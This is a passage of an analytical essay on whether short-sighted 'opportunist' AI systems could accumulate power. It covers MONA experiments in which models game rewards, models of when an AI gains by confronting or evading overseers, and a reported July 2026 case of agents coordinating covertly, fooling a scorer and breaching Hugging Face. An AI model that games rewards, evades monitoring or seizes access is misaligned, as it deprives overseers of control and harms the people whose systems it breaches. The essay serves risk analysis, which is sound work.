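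An opportunist of the strong kind would escape this rule because it neither plans far ahead nor cares about the distant future. Yet Cohen and colleagues' argument includes the condition "if it has the opportunity", which an agent with a short horizon can also meet. If people are about to withhold today's reward and the agent could stop them by gaining a permission within its reach, it already has the incentive that Cohen and colleagues describe. Regulators would also have to recognise a long-term planner, which could be hard if the system looked only one step ahead and relied on learned scores for everything after that. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. That could cover an agent that works alone through hundreds of steps but whose only aim is to finish today's job.

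Developers could instead change how training rewards foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can earn credit for a payoff that comes much later, so a system can learn to set things up for itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains a system to choose the action with the highest value of

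immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Like the reward functions in the 2022 proof, it moves the value of the future into the present. Here, though, the value comes from the overseer's judgement and not from what actually happens, so the system has no incentive to learn a strategy whose merits the overseer cannot see.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the method with ordinary training on three tasks:

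- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA it scored lower on its own tests and better on the separate ones.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
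- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

In each case, the system had to prepare to cheat by writing an easy test, hiding a clue or blocking a camera at one step to benefit at a later one. MONA removes the incentive to prepare. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

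A system doesn't need to prepare an opportunity that already exists. If the camera had already broken, the agent could collect the second reward without blocking it, unless the overseer marked the move down. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Copying a password from a shared file is also a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which a system could do something unacceptably dangerous, and they admit that this may severely constrain strongly superhuman systems.

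The method would still help against an opportunist. It would discourage the system from creating openings, and overseers would only have to recognise an improper gain, which is often easier than detecting a scheme spread over many steps. But they would have to do so reliably, because the system would still have an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Training might also have given the system motives that no longer depend on the current reward.

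This protection would reduce a system's performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system that learns only from what overseers expect to work would struggle to discover such a move. Basing approval on real results would recover some of that performance but bring back the danger. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the system learned to pass on nationality again. They do not recommend the method for today's systems because they think developers can still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating.

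A simpler measure is to give each system less to do. Redwood Research suggests that a developer could divide a broad task such as "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" among many fitness-seekers instead of giving it to one. Each would have a small task, such as improving one part of training on a limited budget. In the deadline model this makes *T* smaller, so fewer slow routes to power are worth taking. Smaller tasks also need fewer resources, which leaves less reason to take more. However, systems focused only on their own small tasks may collaborate badly, much as departments in a large bureaucracy do. Smaller tasks also do not remove the incentive to use an immediate gain, and if access taken during one task still works in the next, a later system can benefit from it without having planned anything.

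## How openings arise and what acting early costs

A system seeking more access still has to find an opening and use it, which is step 2 of the opportunist argument. Openings can come from crises, security lapses, and access that people have already granted for legitimate work. But using an opening early is risky, because people may catch the system while they can still stop it.

### Crises

In a crisis, people may hand over authority faster than usual, suspend checks that slow them down, and have less attention for monitoring AI systems. A power company that normally has an engineer approve every change to the grid might let an AI system make changes alone during a blackout. Within an hour, the system would have authority that the company might otherwise have refused it for years.

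*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI develops from systems that transform the economy into superintelligence over six months to three years. War between states, misuse by a malicious group, a power grab by a company or a country, and rogue AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time. At least three developers are within six months of each other, so none wants to pause. The companies and the military each partly control the technology, and nobody has settled when the military should take over. Everyone makes plausible decisions under time pressure, but something still goes irreversibly wrong. An engineer who suspected an AI system of exceeding its authority in such a period might not know whom to tell, or might find that person busy with a more serious problem.

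Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents this as the median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. It describes how checks might fail and is not evidence of how often they do. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more general reason to expect crises to cluster. Harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could worsen one another until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. If so, an opportunistic AI that missed one opening might soon have another.

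Desperate people can also create an opening deliberately. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, discusses Miller's point that someone who is dying or on the losing side of a war might release an AI system they know to be dangerous. This would be rational if they cared mainly about their own survival and preferred even a small chance of rescue to near-certain death. The system would not have to escape or deceive anyone.

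A crisis can also close openings. A government that suspected its AI systems of causing an emergency would probably disconnect some of them, and a nervous company might revoke permissions it had granted carelessly. Crises therefore help an opportunistic AI most when people blame something else and think AI can help.

### Security lapses and existing access

A security lapse makes it easy for an AI system to gain access because someone has neglected the work that would have kept it out. For example, an administrator leaves a company and nobody closes her account, or a team forgets about an unmonitored test server. Unlike a crisis, which passes, a lapse like this can last until somebody happens to find it.

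Lapses also become more common as companies use more agents. If an agent finds a working credential it should not have in one task out of a thousand, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day creates about ten openings a day. An agent may need little skill to notice them, since maintaining software involves reading the files where people leave passwords. The uncertain part of step 2 is whether the agent would use what it finds, which depends on its motives and the risk.

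A system can misuse access it already has without getting past any barrier. Suppose a company lets an agent buy computing capacity for the company's projects. If the agent has another use for the capacity, it can buy more immediately, and the purchase will look much like the legitimate ones.

Sotala expects competition to push companies into granting such access despite the danger. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software fault in 2012, yet financial companies still trusted programs with enormous sums. The risk may deter established companies, but start-ups could then overtake them by being less careful.

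An AI system can also gain authority without formal permission. If its advice has usually been right, people may stop checking it, and an official who follows the advice is safer from blame than one who overrules it. Sotala mentions missile defense systems whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The operators still made the decision, but may not have had time to assess the plan.

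Existing access is probably the hardest kind of opening to close. A company that removes an agent's purchasing authority also loses the work it granted that authority for, whereas it loses almost nothing by closing a forgotten account, since nobody benefits from the account.

### When a system stops cooperating

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a hostile system cooperates until it is strong enough to win. Sotala points out that rivals can make waiting that long a bad strategy. Suppose two AI systems could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

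Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of taking over if it tries now and a 30% chance if it waits a year. Without rivals, it should wait. But if there is an 80% chance that a rival will win during that year, waiting leaves it with only a 6% chance (0.2 × 30%), so it should act now.

In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build systems that are misaligned but not yet enormously capable. Many of these systems turn on humanity, despite knowing they will probably fail, because they reason that another prototype may be stronger. People contain them, but only after some have done catastrophic damage. The threshold for non-cooperation, meaning how capable a system must be before it turns on its developers, could therefore be very low, and lower still for a system that wants only enough independence to protect itself from stronger rivals.

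*Defect or Cooperate* adds the possibility of sharing. An imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips can try to grab everything, with probability *F* of success. Or it can cooperate and receive a tenth of everything, provided no other AI grabs everything first, which has probability *G*. Grabbing is better when *F* is greater than *G*/10, so the AI needs more than a 9% chance of success if it is 90% confident that no rival will succeed, but only more than 2% if it is 20% confident.

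The threat of shutdown can have a similar effect. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares two policies for an agent that earns one point per step. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step. If it confronts them, it gives up the current point, pays any further cost of the conflict, and then earns a point per step forever. With no further cost, the policies are worth

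cooperate: 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

confront: *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 points to the agent and confronting is worth 99. But Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If failure would leave the agent with nothing, it should confront only when its chance of success is greater than about one half (50/99).

| Risk of shutdown per step | Chance of success needed if *γ* = 0.99 | Chance of success needed if *γ* = 0.9 |
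|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | never worth trying |
| 10% | 9% | 58% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |

A far-sighted agent under serious threat would attempt a takeover even with a very low chance of success. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would never attempt one, however great the threat, because it cares so little about the future it would be saving.

All these systems act early because they care about the long run and fear losing it, so they are closer to hurried schemers than to opportunists in the strong sense. A system with short-term aims would act early because a better chance next year is worthless to it. Redwood Research writes that most fitness-seekers cannot wait patiently for humans to put them in charge, because they can get what they want only during the current episode or task. They usually have little reason to gamble, since cooperating will probably earn them a good score, but they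 have more reason when a task is going badly. Redwood Research imagines a short-sighted system making a brazen attempt to rescue a failing run, which resembles the behavior of Sotala's desperate AIs on a smaller scale.

### The odds of getting caught

The main objection to step 2 rests on this impatience. A system that cannot wait will act before it is strong enough, and people will notice and correct the problem while they still can. Redwood Research calls this property noticeability and expects most fitness-seekers to have it at first. Many are also too short-sighted to care whether people catch them later.

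A simple model shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a system repeatedly tries to make some gain that people will not be able to take back. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *c*, people catch the system and remove it for good. Otherwise nothing happens and it tries again. If *E* is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then

*E* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*E*,

which gives

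*E* = *s*/(*s* + *c*).

If *s* is 1% and *c* is 10%, the system has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. Trying again doesn't help it much, because each attempt also risks getting caught. If a takeover required two such gains, the chance would fall to about 0.8%.

If fifty independent systems each have these odds and people deal with each one separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (10/11)⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If the first capture leads people to stop all fifty, and the attempts come one at a time, the chance stays at 9%, because the outcome depends only on whether a success or a capture comes first.

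Most real cases would fall in between. If people stop every system only after *m* captures, the chance that at least one system succeeds before then is 1 − (*c*/(*s* + *c*))^*m*.

| Captures before people stop all fifty systems | Chance that at least one succeeds first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 50 | 99% |

So the strength of the objection depends on people responding to the first warning or two instead of treating each case as an isolated fault.

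A crisis could weaken it further by making many systems act at once. If all fifty make their first attempt before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or just under 40%, even if people stop everything immediately afterwards.

The 99% figure is too high for many real situations because it assumes that attempts are independent. Fifty copies of one model may all try the same thing and fail for the same reason, in which case they are little more dangerous than one. The calculation also keeps the odds fixed, although both the system and the people watching it can learn from a failed attempt.

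### Whether a warning would change anything

People may see the warnings and carry on. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI agents regularly try to switch off their guardrails and deceive their users, and developers regularly catch them. No single failure is bad enough to justify drastic action, and the benefits so far clearly outweigh the harms. When asked why they still use such systems, the developers reply, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding". Hobbhahn adds that the developers are right, in a narrow sense, about the systems they have, but the danger comes from more capable successors.

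Redwood Research also doubts that the misbehaviour of fitness-seekers would ever be incriminating enough to make developers much more cautious. It may worsen so gradually that people get used to it, and it can look like an honest attempt to follow instructions. Developers already tolerate systems that cheat on test cases. People noticed when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but companies kept using agents.

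This reply works better for small gains than for large ones. People are more likely to overlook a borrowed password than an attempt to seize a data centre, so an opportunist that takes only small things might get away with it many times. But those small gains have to add up to something large without provoking the response that one large grab would have.

Developers who do respond may make matters worse if they train the system not to repeat what they caught it doing. Redwood Research warns that this may teach the system to misbehave less visibly. It also warns of what it calls a ratchet, in which repeated rounds of training favour systems with longer-term and more ambitious motives, because those systems have a reason to behave well while they are being watched.

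Suppose a developer starts with 100 candidate systems, of which 90 are impatient and grab whatever they can, while 10 are patient and wait until nobody could stop them. Each round of testing exposes half of the remaining impatient systems, and the developer discards those. After five rounds, about 3 impatient systems remain alongside all 10 patient ones, raising the patient share from 10% to nearly 80%. Real training changes a system instead of selecting from many, and it may remove the bad motive altogether. It favors patience only to the extent that it hides the motive instead.

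Redwood Research suggests using the impatience of fitness-seekers to find them. In an "honest test", the developer offers a system a high reward for revealing evidence of its own misalignment. A system that wants only reward has no reason to refuse. But if developers then withdraw every system that confesses, they again favour systems that keep quiet because they distrust the offer or want to stay in use. Redwood Research thinks the evidence would be more valuable as a reason to slow down and pay for more careful training, which might stop this selection for systems that hide their misalignment.

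The ratchet is a good reason to worry even though impatient systems are easy to catch. But it does little to support the opportunist argument, because a system that waits for years until nobody can stop it is a schemer, and its takeover would be planned. Training could also produce an intermediate case, a system that has no plan but has learned to avoid any gain that people might notice. If that reduced *c* from 10% to 1% while *s* stayed at 1%, the system's chance of eventual success would rise from 9% to 50%.

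### What closing openings would do to the odds

If a single system can keep trying, its chance of eventually succeeding depends only on the ratio of *c* to *s*. Either halving *s* or doubling *c* reduces that chance from 9% to just under 5%. If the system has time for only one attempt, its chance is *s*. Catching it afterwards may stop other systems, but it doesn't undo the gain, and the prospect of capture won't deter a system that doesn't care what happens after its task. Removing openings is therefore a more dependable defence against short-sighted systems than punishing their use.

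Closing a forgotten account or limiting an agent's permissions to its current job reduces *s*, and better monitoring raises *c*. A crisis could raise *s* and lower *c* at the same time, so it would help to decide beforehand which checks must continue in an emergency and when any extra authority expires.

With many systems, the response to the first capture matters more than either number. If people doubled *c* but dealt with fifty independent systems one by one, the chance of at least one success would fall only from 99% to 91%. If they instead treated the first capture as a warning about all fifty and closed the same opening everywhere before the next attempt, they could keep that chance close to the figure for a single system.

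In Saklakov's model, agents that cooperate face the risk of shutdown, so shutting systems down more readily gives a far-sighted agent more reason to fight. An agent that expects to be shut down only if it misbehaves has a reason to cooperate, but developers can't fully limit shutdown to misbehavior, since they will sometimes want to replace a system that has done nothing wrong. Saklakov argues that no peaceful arrangement is stable if an agent would lose nothing by confronting people and both sides know it, because people who foresee the attack will try to shut the agent down first.

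## How small gains add up, and when they do not

An agent that copies a password to finish one job may still be able to use it months later, even if it never intended to. Cases like this came up in the comments on *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, where a reader objected that the post's definition of a behavioural schemer would cover almost every AI catastrophe, because almost all involve actions that gain AIs long-term power. The author replied that gaining power has to be the purpose of the action, and the definition now includes the word "intended".

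The author and the reader discussed a story in which machines disable sensors, seize data centres and stop or kill anyone who would intervene, to keep their measurements looking perfect. The reader took the killings as a deliberate bid for lasting power, since dead people cannot intervene again. The author tentatively thought the machines were only protecting themselves in the short term, and the reader conceded that lasting power could be a side effect of that.

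How long a change lasts does not depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Carlsmith thinks a system that wants only a high reward for the current episode might plausibly try to seize control of the process that gives rewards. If it succeeded, people might still not have regained control when the episode ended. But Carlsmith also points out that an agent with short-term aims is more likely to give up power after using it. It might stop paying for a server, for example, or leave a password behind when its session ends. Gains made as side effects can add up only if they last after the system loses interest in them, or if another system takes them over.

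### A model of accumulation

A simple model shows when gains add up. A system starts with nothing. In each round it gains a fixed amount *g* and earns a return *r* on what it already holds. It also loses a share *d* of its holdings as people repair flaws and revoke access. If it holds *P* now, in the next round it will hold

*P* + *g* + *rP* − *dP*.

With *g* = 2, *r* = 0 and *d* = 0.1, holdings level off at 20, where the system gains 2 and loses 2 each round. With *r* = 0.15, the return is larger than the loss, and holdings pass 50 after 17 rounds.

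| Return (*r*), with *g* = 2 and *d* = 0.1 | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 0.15 | 25 | 419 | 5,220 | none |

In practice, *r* represents all the ways an earlier gain makes a later one easier, such as by adding computing capacity that can run more copies of the system. An opportunist gets these returns only as a by-product of what it is already doing. It would not delay today's task to build up its holdings for next year, so its *r* is probably lower than a planner's.

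The loss rate *d* covers expired passwords, patched flaws, wiped servers and cancelled permissions. It also covers whatever the system abandons, and an opportunist probably abandons more than a planner does. A critic of step 3 can therefore argue that short-term aims both lower *r* and raise *d*.

Some gains are much harder to reverse than others. Carlsmith contrasts an AI system that a laboratory shuts down after noticing it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. People may also decide that reversing a gain is not worth the disruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which Britain settled by law in 1846. Such choices become hard to reverse because of sunk costs, established routines and the need for everyone to change together. A company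 that has built its software around an agent's wide permissions might leave them in place for similar reasons.

There is some evidence about how well agents can keep their gains. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. In the model's terms, *g* was above zero but *d* was still high. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

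### How much people have to take back

Suppose the point of no return in step 4 is a line at *L*. People can keep the system from ever passing it only if

*d* ≥ *r* + *g*/*L*.

If an AI gains *g* = 2 each round and earns a return of *r* = 0.15 on what it already holds, people have to take back at least 19% of its holdings every round to keep it from crossing the line at *L* = 50. Even with no return, they have to take back at least 4%, because small gains can add up to *L* without compounding if hardly any are reversed.

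One thorough clean-up only delays the system unless people use the extra time to change *g*, *r* or *d*. With *r* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.1, the system holds 43 after 15 rounds. If people then take back nine-tenths of that, it needs another 15 rounds to pass 50 instead of another 2. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cleared an unauthorised message board that its agents were using in July 2026 and patched the flaw they had exploited, but two days later the agents had rebuilt the board in a different way.

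The line can also move. Carlsmith notes that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's abilities. He expects future defences to be much better than those of 2021, partly because they will use AI. If the line starts at 50 and rises by 3% per round, the system in the last example needs 28 rounds to cross it, but at 5% per round it never does.

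People may also respond more strongly as the losses grow. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. If *d* starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 for every 10 units the system holds, holdings level off at about 47, just below the line, even with *r* = 0.15.

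But a strong response is not certain. Carlsmith's own counterexample is climate change, which continues to get worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed on the problem in the 1980s. The loss rate could even fall as holdings rise, for example if an agent gained control of the logs people use to find intrusions. Step 5 covers whether a system without a plan would defend its gains in this way.

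### When taking the best gain each time works

The model treats power as a single quantity, like a bank balance. In reality, a system gains particular things, and the most useful one available now may not belong to the most useful combination. Computer scientists call a rule that always takes the best next item a greedy algorithm. In *Greed is Still Good*, Bai and Bilmes (2018) describe it as "inherently myopic", but also as one of the most successful algorithms in practice.

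The greedy rule works well when gains have diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to a collection than it would to any part of that collection. A tenth server, for example, usually adds less than the first. A 1978 proof shows that, given such returns, the greedy rule reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total if the agent can take a fixed number of items and no item lowers the total.

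The proof compares the total value of what the agent holds with that of the best possible set of *k* items. Adding that whole set would at least close the gap. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each item separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so at least one item must close at least 1/*k* of the gap. An agent following the greedy rule picks an item at least as good, so each choice leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best total, which is never more than 37%.

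The rule fails when items are worthless apart and valuable together. Consider an agent that can take two of these four items:

| Item | Value alone |
|---|---|
| An extra server | 5 |
| Permission to search more files | 4 |
| An encrypted archive of administrators' passwords | 0 |
| The key to the archive | 0 |

The archive and the key are worth 100 together. A greedy agent, which picks one item at a time by immediate gain, takes the server and then the search permission, for a total of 9. An agent that compares pairs takes the archive and the key and gets 100. The greedy agent would still get 9 if that pair were worth a million, because it never considers the two items together.

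Bai and Bilmes measure this problem by comparing what an item is worth alone with what it adds when the agent already has everything else. For items that only ever make one another more valuable, the greedy rule is certain to reach at least 1 − *κ* of the best total, where

*κ* = 1 − the lowest value of (worth alone ÷ worth when added last).

If every item is worth at least half as much alone as when added last, the guarantee is at least 50%. The archive is worth nothing alone, so *κ* is 1 and there is no guarantee.

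They also prove that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − *κ* for every problem of this kind, unless a central conjecture of computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. A planner that had to search thousands of unfamiliar items for the right combination could therefore struggle too. But this is a worst case, and real combinations usually come with clues. For example, a system that finds an encrypted archive can infer that a key exists.

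Other cases fall between these extremes. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) uses a ratio *γ* to measure how much of a group's joint value its items contribute when the agent adds them separately. The greedy rule reaches at least 1 − *e*^(−*γ*) of the best total, which is 63% if *γ* is 1, 39% if it is 0.5 and about 10% if it is 0.1.

These results complicate step 3. If gains make later gains easier, their returns do not simply diminish, and the 63% guarantee may not apply. An opportunist does best when each gain is useful by itself and more useful with others. The guarantees are also relative to the best total possible from the same number of gains, which may or may not be enough for a takeover.

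### Which kind of asset power is

Money, computing capacity and credentials are useful in almost any amount, so a greedy system could keep collecting them. Other forms of power need many parts at once. Carlsmith notes that developing technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars. A half-built factory makes no chips, so it is easier to imagine an opportunist gaining access to thousands of computers than building the industry that would let it run them without people.

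However, people may supply the missing parts. If the agent in the example already had the key because its job required it, the archive alone would be worth 100, and a greedy agent would take it first. Companies that automate their factories, warehouses and power stations for ordinary business reasons could supply missing parts on a larger scale. A system would not have to plan how to combine these facilities if people had already connected them.

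An agent that habitually takes every permission with no downside might also collect the archive and later the key without knowing that they belong together. This works only while such gains have almost no downside. A small risk of losing its current access would deter an agent that saw no immediate value in the archive, whereas a planner might accept the risk.

### Whose gains add up

An AI agent may exist only for the length of a task, so a takeover may depend on the combined gains of many agents rather than on what one system accumulates. Those gains may overlap. Suppose ten agents each have access to a random tenth of a company's machines. Together they can reach about 65% of the machines (1 − 0.9¹⁰), not all of them. If the agents have no common aim, an administrator can also cut off one without the others resisting.

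Separate gains can add up to more than people can reverse. If a security team can undo 50 units of improper access per round and each agent gains 2, the team can keep up with 25 agents. With 40 agents, the backlog grows by 30 units per round, even though no agent's gains compound and no agent knows about the others. If a crisis took away half the team, the backlog would grow with far fewer agents. Automated defences could prevent this, but only if people expand them as quickly as they add agents.

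Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position among many power-seeking systems to that of chimpanzees, which have very little power relative to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. The comparison partly supports the opportunist argument, because people gained power over chimpanzees without needing a plan against them. But people did make long-term plans for their own purposes and cooperated on a large scale, so the comparison does not show that short-sighted, unconnected systems could gain similar power over humans.

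Copies of one model are likely to notice the same openings and may leave behind things that later copies can use. A script that one agent wrote to get around a restriction could stay in a shared folder, and the next agent might run it because it makes the job easier. Unrelated systems could also use what was left there. The access the script gives would then last longer than any of the agents, and *d* would depend on how often people clear out shared folders rather than on how long each agent runs.

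*Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* describes the possibility that a few copies develop long-term misaligned values and write them into shared memory or further training data, so that later copies adopt them. A group of opportunists could become schemers this way, and they could then use what they had already gathered to pursue a long-range plan.

Agents can inherit access without cooperating, but when they coordinate, they act partly for the sake of what others will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did more than inherit access. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been leaving one another notes about what they found, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

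Coordination matters most for assets that are useless apart. If one agent holds an encrypted archive and another holds the key, neither can read the archive until one of them shares. Servers and money add up without such sharing. Uncoordinated agents could therefore gain access to many separate systems and still be unable to do anything that requires those systems to work together, such as running a power grid against its operators' wishes.

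### When damage accumulates instead of power

Small events can also add up to a catastrophe without giving any AI system power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, less severe disruptions gradually make society less resilient until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

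Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust their institutions riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

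Under the decisive hypothesis, the disruption has one source, reaches almost every part of society and accelerates in one direction. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause local disruptions, which spread through particular connections and make one another worse. Like the opportunist argument, the accumulative hypothesis does not require any single event to be large or any system to plan the result.

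But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the accumulation is of damage. When the electricity fails, people have lost much of their ability to govern themselves, but no AI system has gained that ability. The systems that spread false stories and destabilised markets do not command armies or allocate food. In Bales's terms, the collapse would incapacitate people without AI dominating them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is even further from describing takeover, because it uses "accumulative AI risk" for harms that develop through people's repeated everyday interactions with AI.

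Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread widely, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since connections also let people send help and copy solutions that work.

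*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the risks worse. It argues that people would organise against a change that harmed them, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers did by striking over AI. In the accumulation model, the objection is that both scenarios set *d* too low. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries but expects society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as disruptions accumulate. Resistance also might not restore stability, because according to the same critique it would lead to serious social conflict, which could create new openings.

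Damage to society could still help an opportunistic system by lowering the line it has to cross. In the model, a system with no return on its holdings levels off at 20 and never reaches a line at 50. If a series of crises weakened people's ability to respond enough to lower the line to 15, the same system would cross it within 14 rounds of starting. However, the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario would also cut power to many of the data centres such a system would depend on.

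## What AI agents have done when openings appeared

Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a hacking exercise in a sealed environment, and nobody had told any of them to attack a real company. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. The attack is unusually useful evidence because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and outside researchers later studied it.

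Those researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report also covers what happened before and after.

### From impossible tasks to an attack

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that came up on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

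The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a store on OpenAI's network, and they learned to leave messages in it. This began during training in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. By late June, agents had gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and wiped the messages, but the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

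By the next evening the agents had a new message board. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR.

The agents worked out within a few hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

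The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files. Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers, and in under 13 hours the group went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several. About 700 agents took part.

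Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate intrusion into its own systems.

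### What the agents were after

The agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* therefore corrected the outlet's earlier coverage, which had assumed, as many people did at first, that the agents wanted to steal them. METR used AI tools to label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

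| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

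These counts are rough because METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, but they fit step 1 of the opportunist argument well. Two-thirds of the agents wanted access that might be useful for many things, and almost all of them wanted something that would help with a task due to end within days. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewer Dwarkesh Patel compared the agents to people who join a riot because it is already happening. Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, agreed there was "a little bit of that vibe".

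Some agents also took risks to help the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Several agents set up scripts that would report to the board when the scorer ran, even though a mistake could make them fail their own tasks. Others tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, they could not get the original back.

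In most of these sacrifices, the agent probably gave up little. Many agents had already seen the answer to their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One such agent had a large budget left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

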